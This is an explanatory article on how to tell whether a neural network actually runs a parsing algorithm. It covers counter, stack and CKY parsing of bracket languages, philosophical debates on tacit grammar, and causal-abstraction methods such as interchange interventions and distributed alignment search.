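# What It Means for a Neural Network to Implement a Parsing Algorithm

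## Counters, stacks and charts: three ways to parse a string

A parsing algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that finds the grammatical structure of a string, or decides whether it has one. Compilers run such algorithms on programs, and language software runs them on sentences. A neural network can do similar work without anyone programming a parser into it. Training on examples can be enough for a network to tell balanced brackets from unbalanced ones. Suppose a network and a textbook parser accept exactly the same strings, so that their answers can't tell them apart. Could the parser still be the only one running the textbook algorithm, and if so, what would make that true?

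The difference would have to be in the steps between input and output, so the steps of the algorithms matter. Three algorithms are enough for most purposes. The first uses a counter, which holds a single whole number. The second uses a stack, a list in which only the most recently added item can be read or removed. The third, CKY (short for Cocke, Kasami and Younger), fills in a table.

### Grammars, trees and brackets

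A context-free grammar is a finite set of rewriting rules. On the left of each rule stands one nonterminal, a symbol for a category of phrase. On the right stands a sequence of nonterminals, of symbols from the language itself, or of both. Here is a grammar for balanced round brackets:

S → SS, S → LR, S → LX, X → SR, L → "(", R → ")"

S is the start symbol and covers any balanced string. X is a helper category that covers a balanced string followed by one extra closing bracket. A derivation begins with S and applies rules until no nonterminals remain. One derivation of "(())" is S ⇒ LX ⇒ (X ⇒ (SR ⇒ (LRR ⇒ ((RR ⇒ (()R ⇒ (()). A tree of the derivation, with each nonterminal above the symbols that replaced it, shows the structure of the string.

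A grammar is ambiguous if it gives some string more than one tree. The rule S → SS makes this one ambiguous, since "()()()" can group its first two pairs together or its last two. The alternative grammar S → (S)S, S → ε, where ε is the empty string, gives every balanced string exactly one tree. *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls two grammars weakly equivalent if they generate the same strings but assign them different structures, and strongly equivalent if the structures also match, up to the names of the nonterminals. So even before we consider how a machine parses, knowing which strings a grammar generates is not enough to determine their structure.

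A recogniser determines whether a grammar generates a given string. A parser in the strict sense returns the string's tree, or all its trees. A language model predicts the next symbol. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, distinguish acceptors, which consume a whole string before deciding, from generators, which must determine at every step what may follow. With balanced brackets, for example, either bracket may follow "((", but after "(())" the string must either end or continue with an opening bracket.

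Recognising a string and parsing it are more closely related than they seem. Lee knows of no recognition algorithm for context-free grammars that does not implicitly compute parse information (*Fast Context-Free Grammar Parsing Requires Fast Boolean Matrix Multiplication*). But that remark is about published algorithms for context-free grammars in general, so a network's correct yes-or-no answers on one bracket language don't show that it represents a parse tree internally.

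Dyck-k is the set of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket. By a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger, every context-free language can be made from one of these bracket languages by intersecting it with a language that a finite-state machine can recognise, then renaming the symbols. For this reason, Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, cautiously describes nested brackets as representative of hierarchical structure in general. The depth at a point in a string is the number of brackets still open there, and Dyck-(k, m) contains the strings of Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds m. Hewitt and colleagues introduced this limit because sentences rarely nest one clause in the middle of another more than three deep.

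If at most m brackets can be open at once, a recogniser has only finitely many situations to distinguish, so a finite list of states and transitions is enough. For Dyck-(1, 3), five states are enough, one for each depth from 0 to 3 and one for failure. A network that handles every string up to some depth may have learned such a list, and its answers on those strings would not show whether it had.

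### A number or a list

The counter algorithm for Dyck-1 adds one at "(" and subtracts one at ")". It rejects if a closing bracket arrives when the counter is at zero, and accepts if the counter is at zero when the string ends. Both conditions are necessary, since the unbalanced string "())(" would also end at zero. The stack algorithm pushes (adds) an item at "(" and pops (removes) one at ")". It rejects if a closing bracket arrives when the stack is empty, and accepts if the stack is empty when the string ends. The two algorithms run as follows on "(())".

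| Symbol read | Counter | Stack, newest item on the right |
|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | ( |
| ( | 2 | ( ( |
| ) | 1 | ( |
| ) | 0 | empty |

With one type of bracket, all the items on the stack are identical, so the stack carries no information beyond its height, which equals the counter after every symbol. Anyone who claims that a network trained on Dyck-1 runs a stack rather than a counter therefore needs to explain how the two would differ.

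A second type of bracket separates counters from stacks. Take "([)]", which is badly nested. Two counters, one for round and one for square brackets, never go below zero and both end at zero, so a machine that checks only these conditions accepts the string. A stack machine rejects it because a square bracket is on top of the stack when the round closing bracket arrives. Twenty open brackets of two types can be arranged in 2²⁰ orders, about a million, and each order requires a different sequence of closing brackets. The two counters can distinguish only the 21 ways of dividing twenty brackets between the types. Adding more counters doesn't help. As Merrill explains, the number of memory configurations a counter machine can reach grows polynomially with the length of the string, whereas Dyck-k with two or more types needs exponentially many.

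This limit holds for machines that take one step per symbol. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) cites an early result that a machine with two counters and unlimited computation time is Turing-complete, meaning it can compute anything a computer can.

Counters can recognize some languages that a stack cannot. Two counters can easily check strings of the form aⁿbⁿcⁿ, with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. A stack cannot, because once the b's have cancelled the a's, nothing remains to check the c's against. A deterministic stack machine, one with no choice about its next move, also has trouble when the right move depends on symbols it has not yet read. Merrill gives the example of a language in which n a's are followed by either n or 2n b's. The machine would have to decide at the first b whether each b cancels a whole a or half of one, but that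 depends on how many b's there are. The English sentence "The old man the boat" poses the same difficulty, because "man" turns out to be the verb.

### The chart

CKY can handle such cases because it does not choose a single analysis early. It builds a chart with one cell for every span (unbroken stretch of the string) and records in each cell every nonterminal that can generate that span. The grammar must be in Chomsky normal form, which means that the right-hand side of every rule is either two nonterminals or a single terminal, as in the six rules above. Any context-free grammar can be converted to this form and still generate the same strings, except the empty string, but the trees may change.

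On "(())", the algorithm first enters L for positions 1 and 2 and R for positions 3 and 4. It then fills in the spans of length two. Span 2–3 consists of an L and an R, so the rule S → LR puts S in its cell. Spans 1–2 and 3–4 stay empty because no rule combines L with L or R with R. At length three, span 2–4 splits into the S over 2–3 and the R at 4, so X → SR puts X in its cell. Span 1–3 could split into L and S, but no rule has LS on its right-hand side. Finally, the whole string splits into the L at 1 and the X over 2–4, so S → LX puts S in its cell, which means that the grammar generates the string.

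| | ends at 1 | ends at 2 | ends at 3 | ends at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starts at 1 | L | – | – | S |
| starts at 2 | | L | S | X |
| starts at 3 | | | R | – |
| starts at 4 | | | | R |

The cells can be filled in any order, as long as each one is filled after the cells for shorter spans that it depends on. Jurafsky and Martin go column by column from the left, and upwards within each column, which matches the order in which a reader takes in the words. Going from short spans to long gives the same chart.

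The running time comes from three nested loops, which go over the end of the span, its start, and the point at which to split it. For a string of n symbols, the algorithm examines (n³ − n)/6 splits. That is 10 for four symbols and 84 for eight, and each doubling of a long string multiplies the work by about eight. The algorithm also goes through the rules at every split, so the size of the grammar multiplies the running time. Asymptotically faster methods exist, but they rely on fast matrix multiplication. Lee proved that a parser substantially faster than cubic, with running time that grows only in proportion to the size of the grammar, would yield a correspondingly fast way to multiply matrices of zeros and ones. Practical methods for multiplying matrices that fast have been hard to find.

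CKY takes cubic time, but it represents ambiguity compactly. Under the six rules, ten copies of "()" in a row have 4,862 different trees, while the chart for that string has 210 cells. The number of trees grows exponentially as the string gets longer. As described so far, CKY only recognises strings. To make it a parser, Jurafsky and Martin give each entry pointers to the two smaller entries that produced it and keep every version of an entry, so that the chart contains all the trees.

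### How a transformer processes a string

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives a full definition. In outline, a transformer turns each symbol of the string into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes both the symbol and its position. A series of layers then revises these vectors. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

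Each layer works in two stages. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The network computes a score for each pair of positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds to each position's vector a weighted average of information from the positions it attends to. In language models, a mask limits attention to the position itself and earlier ones. In the second stage, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. Both stages add their results to the vector, so the old contents remain unless something cancels them. After the last layer, the network converts the final vectors into a yes-or-no answer or into probabilities for the next symbol.

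Yang and colleagues also describe a two-layer transformer with hand-chosen weights that checks Dyck-1. It represents "(" as +1 and ")" as −1. Attention in the first layer averages these values over all positions so far, which gives the depth divided by the position number. For "(())", the counter's values were 1, 2, 1, 0, and the averages here are 1, 1, 1/3, 0. The feed-forward stage then writes a positive error value wherever the average is negative, and attention in the second layer averages the errors. The string is balanced if both averages are zero at the last position.

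Every position computes its own average from the original symbols, in parallel. These averages work something like a counter, but the value at position 4 does not come from the value at position 3. Whether this counts as running the counter algorithm depends on which features of the algorithm one considers essential.

A two-layer transformer performs two rounds of attention however long the string is, while the counter loops once per symbol and CKY loops through a number of splits that grows with the cube of the length. For Dyck-1, a single average over the whole prefix can replace the counter's loop. Other languages may have no such replacement, and for those the fixed number of layers limits what the network can recognise.

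### Outputs, probes and ablation

In *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) trained a transformer to label every span of a sentence independently, with no CKY step. On a standard collection of English sentences with hand-checked trees, it scored 95.64 on F1, a combined measure of how many phrases a parser finds and how many of its phrases are right. A comparable parser that runs CKY on top of a transformer scored 95.48 when they reran its code, and took about twice as long. On Chinese, the CKY parser kept a lead. To test whether such a transformer learns CKY, they generated random grammars with a probability attached to each rule, for which CKY always finds the most probable tree. Accuracy fell as these grammars became more ambiguous, and they concluded that the network was probably not running CKY.

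Exact CKY does not lose accuracy when ambiguity rises, so the inference is sound for exact CKY. However, a network that ran the algorithm imperfectly might fail in the same way. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the network runs CKY, only that the two systems give the same answers.

Researchers therefore look at hidden states. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some quantity, such as depth, from those states, then test it on strings it has not seen. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In the hand-built transformer, for example, layers add to vectors without overwriting them, so the original +1 or −1 survives to the last layer. A probe would recover it perfectly there, even though nothing after the first round of attention uses it.

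Ablation tests whether a network uses part of its internal state by removing that part, for instance by setting it to zero, and observing how the outputs change. Setting the averaged depth to zero at every position in the same transformer, before the feed-forward stage reads it, makes the network accept every string, balanced or not. The network therefore needs that part of the state to reject unbalanced strings. This doesn't show that the missing quantity was a depth, let alone one that a counter would have produced, because deleting any signal that rejection depends on would have the same effect. An interchange intervention is a stricter test because the algorithm must predict the particular answer the network gives when its state is replaced with one it has on a different string.

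## Giving the same outputs and running the same procedure

Two systems compute the same function if they give the same output for every input in some agreed set. They run the same algorithm if their intermediate values also correspond and depend on one another in the same way. Two systems can go through identical intermediate values and still run different algorithms if those values depend on one another differently.

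The counter for Dyck-1 computes each depth by adding 1 or −1 to the previous depth. Another machine might compute each depth by summing the +1s and −1s of all the symbols so far. On "(())" both produce 1, 2, 1, 0. If a fault changes the 2 to a 3, the counter carries the error forward, produces 1, 3, 2, 1 and rejects the string. The summing machine produces 1, 3, 1, 0 and accepts the string, because it doesn't use earlier depths to compute later ones.

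In a less detailed description, the two machines do run the same algorithm. They find the depth at every position, then accept if no depth is negative and the last is zero. This description leaves out how the machines compute the depths. It also fits the hand-built transformer that averages over brackets, if we allow for dividing each depth by its position. Even a stack for Dyck-1 becomes a counter if we record only its height. We can keep removing detail until we describe only the function, which is to accept balanced strings and reject the rest. So anyone who claims that a network runs the counter algorithm has to specify which quantities and dependences must match.

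Computer scientists routinely describe algorithms at several levels of detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method for training a network through many small corrections to its weights. Adam is a version of it with a particular schedule for the corrections, and a program running Adam also needs a particular learning rate. That program runs both Adam and stochastic gradient descent. Geiger and his co-authors don't try to define "computational model" precisely, but they exclude recursive functions in the mathematical sense, which specify only which outputs go with which inputs.

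In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr made a related distinction between three levels of description. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the hardware level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Correct answers about brackets are evidence at the computational level, while the claim that a network runs a counter belongs to the algorithmic level. Marr's levels don't specify how detailed a description of an algorithm must be, since both coarse and fine descriptions can belong to the algorithmic level.

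In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they do so through the same steps, built from the same basic operations. A counter machine's basic operations are adding and subtracting one. A transformer can average over a whole string in one operation, so the hand-built transformer is not strongly equivalent to the counter, although one can recover the counter's depths from its averages. For people, Pylyshyn looked to evidence such as how response times grow with the difficulty of a problem. Such evidence helps little with a standard transformer, which does the same amount of computation on every string of a given length.

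### Grammars in the head

Philosophers and linguists argued about this distinction long before transformers existed. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers have a particular grammar implicitly in mind, and that linguists should try to find it, even if another grammar generates the same sentences. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asked what evidence could support such a claim.

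Quine imagined two English grammars that generate exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, meaning that they describe it accurately, but each grammar guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides speakers only if it causes their behaviour and they know the rule and can state it. Both grammars also fit the behaviour of native speakers without guiding it. Chomsky needed an intermediate condition, in which rules direct the behaviour of speakers who cannot state them.

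Quine argued against taking this condition for granted. Grammars that generate the same sentences agree about which strings are well formed, so judgements of well-formedness cannot reveal which grammar guides a speaker. Yet Quine held that if it makes sense to say that one grammar guides the speaker and another does not, the difference must show up in what the speaker is disposed to do in observable circumstances. Someone who claims that one of the grammars guides the speaker must therefore say which other dispositions would show this.

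For example, the rules S → (S)S and S → ε generate exactly the strings of balanced brackets, and so do S → S(S) and S → ε. But in "()()()", S → (S)S makes a phrase of the last two pairs, while S → S(S) makes a phrase of the first two. People's judgements about which strings are balanced cannot be evidence for one grouping over the other. Quine considered asking native speakers which parts of a sentence are its real constituents, but objected that we do not yet understand the question ourselves.

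Quine did not conclude that the idea was empty. He thought it obvious that speakers have some treelike habit for building sentences, since their repertoire is infinite. He also suggested that speakers' readiness to accept certain transformations or inferences might distinguish one grammar from another. Whether Chomsky met the challenge is still disputed. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that he did, but argues against it.

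The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed dispositions of the required kind in 1981, and Martin Davies refined the proposal in 1987. A blog post, *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), retraces the exchange, which concerns a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. One speaker has a separate entry for the meaning of each sentence. Another has twenty rules, one for each word, and a principle for combining a name with a predicate. Both speakers understand all 100 sentences in the same way.

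The two speakers lose and learn sentences differently. If the speaker with rules forgets a name, all ten sentences containing it are lost, while the speaker with the list can forget any one sentence and keep the other 99. Learning an eleventh name would give the speaker with rules ten new sentences, while the speaker with the list would have to learn each of the ten separately. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, describes Evans as holding that a satisfactory theory of meaning must be sensitive to the causal structure of the states that underlie a speaker's dispositions. Evans thus accepts Quine's demand for observable differences but looks for them outside speakers' verdicts on sentences.

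Davies described a case in which patterns of loss mislead. Suppose a speaker stores 100 sentence meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and the cells need nutrients that arrive along the rows and columns. If the supply to one row fails, all ten sentences with that name disappear together, as if the speaker had forgotten a rule, even though the speaker has only a list. Davies concluded that the losses depend on how the nutrients reach the cells and have nothing to do with the information stored there.

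He therefore added a test of revision. If the speaker with rules comes to believe that a name refers to someone else, all ten sentences containing it change meaning, each in the way the new rule requires, whereas overwriting one cell in the grid changes only one sentence. Revision can also show whether the combining principle is a separate rule or part of each predicate's rule. Changing all 100 sentences takes one revision if the principle is separate and ten if it is built into the predicates' rules.

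Ablation can be misread in the same way, because it too shows only what a system loses. An interchange intervention is closer to Davies's test of revision.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether revision escapes the problem. If nutrients can imitate forgetting a rule, some other mechanism might imitate revising one, and Davies had no full account of information with which to exclude it. For example, a grid might have a copying device that, whenever one cell changes, rewrites the other nine in its row to match. But to get every revision right, the device would have to work out what the name contributes to each sentence, and it would then be unclear why we should deny that the speaker has a rule for the name. The worry is stronger if the device handles only the revisions that someone happens to test.

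Crispin Wright raised a different objection: the mirrored causal structure might show sensitivity to syntax alone, in which case it gives no reason to credit speakers with knowledge of what words refer to. Alexander Miller replied that a theory constrained to yield the right meanings is a theory of meaning, whatever its rules are about. The blog post concludes that these states are not knowledge. Evans had already conceded that they are unlike ordinary beliefs, which can serve many projects, whereas tacit rules of language serve only speaking and understanding. These are serious difficulties for a theory of what speakers know, but they matter less for the claim that a network runs a parser, because a parser works on syntax and the claim does not require the network to know anything.

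One could also accept Evans's criterion and expect networks to fail it. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard view among people who model the mind with networks, that a grammar describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour without explaining it. In Quine's terms, the grammar would fit that behaviour without guiding it.

### Could behaviour ever be enough?

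Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known argument that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. Only finitely many conversations fit within the limit, so programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins like the present one and types the next line. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers, for as long as the limit allowed, just by looking things up. The argument only needs the machine to be possible in principle, so it does not matter that nobody could build one.

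A lookup table for brackets would list the balanced strings up to some length and reject everything else. For one type of bracket, the number of balanced strings with n pairs is the nth Catalan number, and each added pair multiplies that number by a factor that approaches four. With two types, every pair can be round or square, so the factor approaches eight. With one type, limiting the nesting depth to four lowers the factor to about three.

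| Pairs | One type | One type, depth at most 4 | Two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 224 |
| 8 | 1,430 | 1,094 | 366,080 |
| 16 | 35,357,670 | 7,174,454 | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 32 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |

As Block's argument implies, a lookup table could therefore always produce the correct outputs for strings up to a fixed length. But a network with a few million weights has no room for hundreds of trillions of entries, so if it handles random strings of 32 pairs correctly, it must be exploiting some regularity in them. We can't tell which regularity from its outputs and memory limit alone.

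### What output tests can show

Errors are often more informative than successes. If a system accepts "([)]", it is not running the stack algorithm correctly, and it has made the mistake that two separate counters, one for each bracket type, would make. A transformer's falling accuracy on ambiguous random grammars was also evidence that it was not running exact CKY.

Success is evidence about a network's procedure when the test strings are longer or more deeply nested than those in training, because a counter or a stack would still work and a table of training strings would not. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) ran such tests in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, which compares seven theories of what transformers can do. They point out that a large enough model can solve a task of any fixed size by memorising a lookup table, so they measured how performance changed as the inputs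 grew.

Altabaa and his colleagues used only balanced strings and had the network predict, at the start and after every bracket, the full set of symbols that could legally come next, counting the end of the string as a symbol. An answer was correct only if every set was right. They decided against asking the network whether strings were balanced, because that test needs unbalanced examples, and it is hard to choose these so that no shortcut works. For example, a network that only checks whether there are as many opening as closing brackets would correctly reject about 90% of unbalanced strings of 64 round brackets drawn at random.

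One experiment trained and tested each network on strings of the same size, which ranged from 8 to 256 pairs across the experiment. The networks had four layers, and the training sets contained between 256 and 65,536 examples. A size counted as solved if, for some amount of training data, at least one of five training runs got 90% of the fresh test strings completely right. Another experiment trained networks on strings of 8 to 32 pairs and tested them on strings of up to 256. It covered three network sizes and nine ways of encoding position, with five runs each, for a total of 135 networks for each kind of bracket language.

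| Language | Trained and tested at the same size | Trained up to 32 pairs, tested up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| One type, depth at most 4 | solved at every size | not solved |
| Two types, depth at most 4 | solved at every size | not solved |
| One type, any depth | solved up to 64 pairs | solved by 1 network in 135 |
| Two types, any depth | solved up to 64 pairs | not solved |

With one bracket type and a depth of at most four, there are only 1,094 strings of eight pairs, and the largest training set would contain practically all of them. Success on these strings means little, because the network could have memorised them. At 32 pairs or more, memorising strings cannot explain success, but tracking a short list of states can. Under the same depth limit, the network needs to track only five depths for one bracket type, or 31 possible stack contents for two.

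In the languages with limited depth, the longer test strings were no deeper than the training strings. A counter, a stack or a short list of states would have continued to work on them, since none of the three depends on the length of the string. The networks failed on these strings, so none of them was running any of the three in a form that works on strings of up to 256 pairs. This doesn't show that transformers cannot run these procedures. Altabaa and colleagues found that success on longer inputs depended strongly on how a network encodes position, and they attribute several failures in their study to training, which does not always find a solution that the architecture can express.

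A low score can also come from how a test collects answers. GPT-5, a language model from 2025, solved most of the study's tasks when it could reason step by step, but not the bracket tasks. Altabaa and colleagues suspect it failed those because the test required it to list every legal symbol at each position.

The only success was on one type of bracket at any depth, by a medium-sized network with no encoding of position except a marker at the start of the string. No training string could be nested more than 32 deep, but more than one in six random balanced strings of 256 pairs are deeper than that. A network that failed on all of those would have scored below 90%, so this one must have handled some strings deeper than any in training. This suggests that it used some form of counting rather than memorising the depths in its training strings.

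The outputs don't show which quantity the network computes. With one type of bracket and no limit on depth, the set of legal next symbols depends only on whether the depth is zero. A network could check this using the number of unclosed brackets, the average that the hand-built transformer uses, or the proportion of opening brackets so far, which is one half when the depth is zero. It could update the quantity from one position to the next or compute it afresh at each. All these procedures give the same answers on balanced strings of every length, so testing on longer balanced strings would not distinguish them.

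## Causal abstraction and the interchange test

An experimenter can stop a neural network partway through its computation, change its internal state and let it continue. If the network keeps a count of open brackets, changing that count should change its output as the counter's rules specify. Causal abstraction is a theory of when two systems respond to such changes in matching ways. It provides a definition of implementation, and the interchange intervention is the corresponding experiment.

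### Two models and the maps between them

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. For strings of eight round brackets, a causal model of the counter needs four variables: the first half of the string, the second half, the depth D after the first half, and the verdict. The mechanism for D counts through the first half. The mechanism for the verdict starts at D and applies the counter's usual rules to the second half. Some first halves, such as "())(", contain a closing bracket with nothing to close. If we leave those out, six remain, and D is 0, 2 or 4.

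A network is a causal model too. Its variables are the numbers in its hidden states, and its weights determine the mechanisms. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and change these variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. But an explanation in terms of thousands of numbers doesn't help people understand what the network is doing.

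Running a model means fixing its inputs and computing every other variable in turn. A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. If we set D to 4, the verdict depends only on that value and the second half of the string. The fault that distinguished the counter from the machine that sums all the symbols was a hard intervention. Supplying an input is also a hard intervention, because it fixes the input variables.

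Call the network L, for low-level, and the counter H, for high-level. An exact transformation links them by two maps. The map τ takes the values of the network's variables to values of the counter's variables, and the map ω takes interventions on the network to interventions on the counter. For every intervention i that ω covers, the maps must satisfy

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left-hand side, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting numbers into a depth and a verdict. On the right-hand side, we translate the intervention first, apply it to the counter, and run the counter. Both procedures must give the same values. The maps may leave out network states that correspond to nothing in the counter, but everything in the counter must have a counterpart in the network. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 paper on computational explanation describes the result as agreement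 between the two models on hypothetical statements as well as factual ones. For example, the network and the counter give the same verdict at the actual depth and would also do so at another depth.

Constructive abstraction is a stricter relation that requires us to sort the network's variables into separate clusters, one for each variable of the counter and one for the variables we ignore. Each of the counter's variables has its own map, so the value of D must be recoverable from D's cluster alone. *Causal Abstraction* shows that any such scheme amounts to three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For a bracket network, we might drop the neurons unrelated to depth, merge the rest into a single variable, and treat every pattern of activity that occurs at depth 2 as the same value.

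Trained networks rarely divide up so neatly, because the same neurons usually contribute to several variables. The 2025 definition by Geiger and colleagues therefore allows a translation first, which describes the network's state in new coordinates from which one can recover the old ones exactly. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network, a relation they call abstraction-under-translation. Whether a network qualifies depends on which translations we permit. Rotating the coordinates is a modest change, but if we allowed any translation, nearly any network that solves a task would count as implementing nearly any algorithm for it.

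### Swapping one depth for another

We cannot try every intervention on a network, because a hidden state can take endlessly many values and most of them correspond to no depth. An interchange intervention uses only values that the network reaches on real inputs. The experimenter runs the network on one string, the source, and records part of its internal state. The experimenter then runs the network on another string, the base, replaces the corresponding part of its state with the recorded one, and lets the run continue. If the network implements the counter, its output should match what the counter gives after the same swap.

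Suppose the base input is "(()(" followed by "))))". The counter reaches D = 2 after four symbols. The next two closing brackets bring it to zero, and the third makes it reject the string as unbalanced. A source input that begins with "((((" has D = 4 at the same point. If 4 replaces 2 in the base run, the four closing brackets bring the count to zero, and the counter's output changes to "balanced". If a network's state after four symbols plays the role of D, copying that state from the source run into the base run should change the network's output in the same way.

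| First half of the source | D in the source | Counter's verdict on the base after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| (((( | 4 | balanced |
|(( | 2 | unbalanced, as before |
| (()) | 0 | unbalanced, as before |

The second half of the source does not affect the prediction, so the experimenter can choose it to make the test harder. If the source is "((((((((", both the source and the base are unbalanced, but the predicted output after the swap is "balanced". A network that gives this output cannot have copied it from either run.

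Swapping in the state from "()((" should not change the verdict, because that first half also has depth 2. If the verdict does change, the two states must differ in some way other than depth, and that difference must affect the verdict.

Whatever state the network has after "((((" counts as its representation of depth 4, so no one has to specify that representation in advance. If "((((" and "(()(" produce the same state, that state would have to represent both 4 and 2, so the abstraction fails under the chosen alignment. A single swap with the wrong result also refutes an exact claim.

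Trained networks rarely get every swap right, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The example has six possible first halves, and six second halves that complete at least one of them. Together they make 36 base strings, 14 of them balanced. Each base can receive its new D from any of the six first halves, which gives 216 swaps. If the network's output matches the counter's after 189 of them, the IIA is 87.5%. If source and base were always the same string, IIA would equal ordinary accuracy.

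The counter's verdict changes in only 96 of the 216 swaps. If an experimenter picks a part of the network that has no influence on the verdict, swapping it never changes the verdict. That is correct for the other 120 swaps, so this irrelevant part scores 56%. If all 16 possible second halves were allowed, there would be 576 swaps but still only 96 changes, and the irrelevant part would score 83%. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call a pair of inputs impactful if the swap changes the algorithm's output, and focus on such pairs. The irrelevant part scores zero on the 96 impactful swaps.

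Some impactful swaps are also more informative than others. In half of the 96, the verdict should change from "balanced" to "unbalanced", which could happen simply because the swap damaged the network's state. Damage is much less likely to explain a change from "unbalanced" to "balanced", because that change requires the new depth to match the closing brackets that follow.

The hand-built transformer that averages +1s and −1s has a part with no influence on its verdict. The average at position 4 equals D/4, so it is the obvious place to look for D. But the transformer computes the averages at later positions directly from the original symbols, so replacing the average at position 4 with one from another of the six first halves never changes the verdict. The transformer classifies every string correctly, yet it scores 56% on the full set of swaps and zero on the impactful ones, so it does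 not implement a counter whose D is that average. In an introduction to the method, the Stanford AI Lab describes trained networks that also have perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs but imperfect IIA.

### Searching for the right direction

Copying an entire hidden state is a crude way to change the depth, because the state may also contain the last bracket, the position in the string and other information. Copying one neuron usually changes too little of the network's representation of depth. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can use a quantity spread over many neurons as easily as one held by a single neuron, and ordinary training doesn't favour giving each variable its own neuron. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

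*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using a network of two neurons. The network takes two inputs, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and decides whether both are true. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

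| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Suppose neuron 1 stands for the first input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping neuron 1 should change the output to "true". Instead, the neurons become 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". The network does encode the first input, but along a direction that matches neither neuron. If we rotate the pair back by 20 degrees before the swap, its coordinates are the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs "true".

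Here the right rotation is obvious because we know the weights' pattern. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds a rotation by training. The experimenter chooses a hidden state to examine and decides how many directions to assign to the variable. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. For each pair of inputs, DAS rotates the base's state and the source's state, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotates back, and lets the network finish. It then measures how far the network's output is from the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error. With a single direction u, a vector of length one, the swap is

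new state = b + (u·s − u·b)u

where b is the base's state, s is the source's, and u·s is the amount of s that lies along u. Everything at right angles to u stays as it was in the base. If the depth lies along u and nothing else does, the swap changes only the depth.

Later work reduced the computation needed for the search. A full rotation of a state with n numbers requires n directions, and *RAVEL* (2024) describes a version that learns only those assigned to the variable. Researchers using the original method have to choose the number of directions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, which also learns this number, using a mask that controls how much each rotated coordinate contributes to the swap.

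Because DAS adjusts the rotation until the swaps succeed, a high score on the training pairs might only mean that the rotation fits those pairs. A proper test uses new pairs, and preferably new strings. The eight-bracket example is too small for this, because most new pairs would reuse first halves from training. With longer strings, one could train the rotation on some first halves and test it on others with the same range of depths. Geiger and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that more powerful search methods are more capable of overfitting, and may find a variable that exists only on the narrow set of inputs used in the search.

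*Finding Alignments* reports scores on the training pairs, so they measure how well a rotation can fit but not how well it generalises. In one task, a network receives four objects and must decide whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. The proposed algorithm compares each pair, then compares the two results. In a small network that solved the task perfectly, DAS found directions for both comparisons with an IIA of 100%. A search through groups of neurons reached 60%, and the grouping of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. A rival algorithm, in which the intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, scored about 50%, no better than chance.

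Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights, which got only half the answers right. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layers were far larger than their inputs, because these had more random structure to exploit. A large network's IIA is therefore hard to interpret without the IIA of an untrained network of the same size.

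Even a perfect score on new strings leaves some doubt about what the directions contain. Suppose the state after four symbols holds an exact copy of those four brackets, and the network computes the depth only later. Swapping the copies then gives the network the source's first half followed by the base's second half. If the network classifies ordinary strings correctly, it will produce the predicted classification in all 216 swaps, even though the swapped state does not contain the depth.

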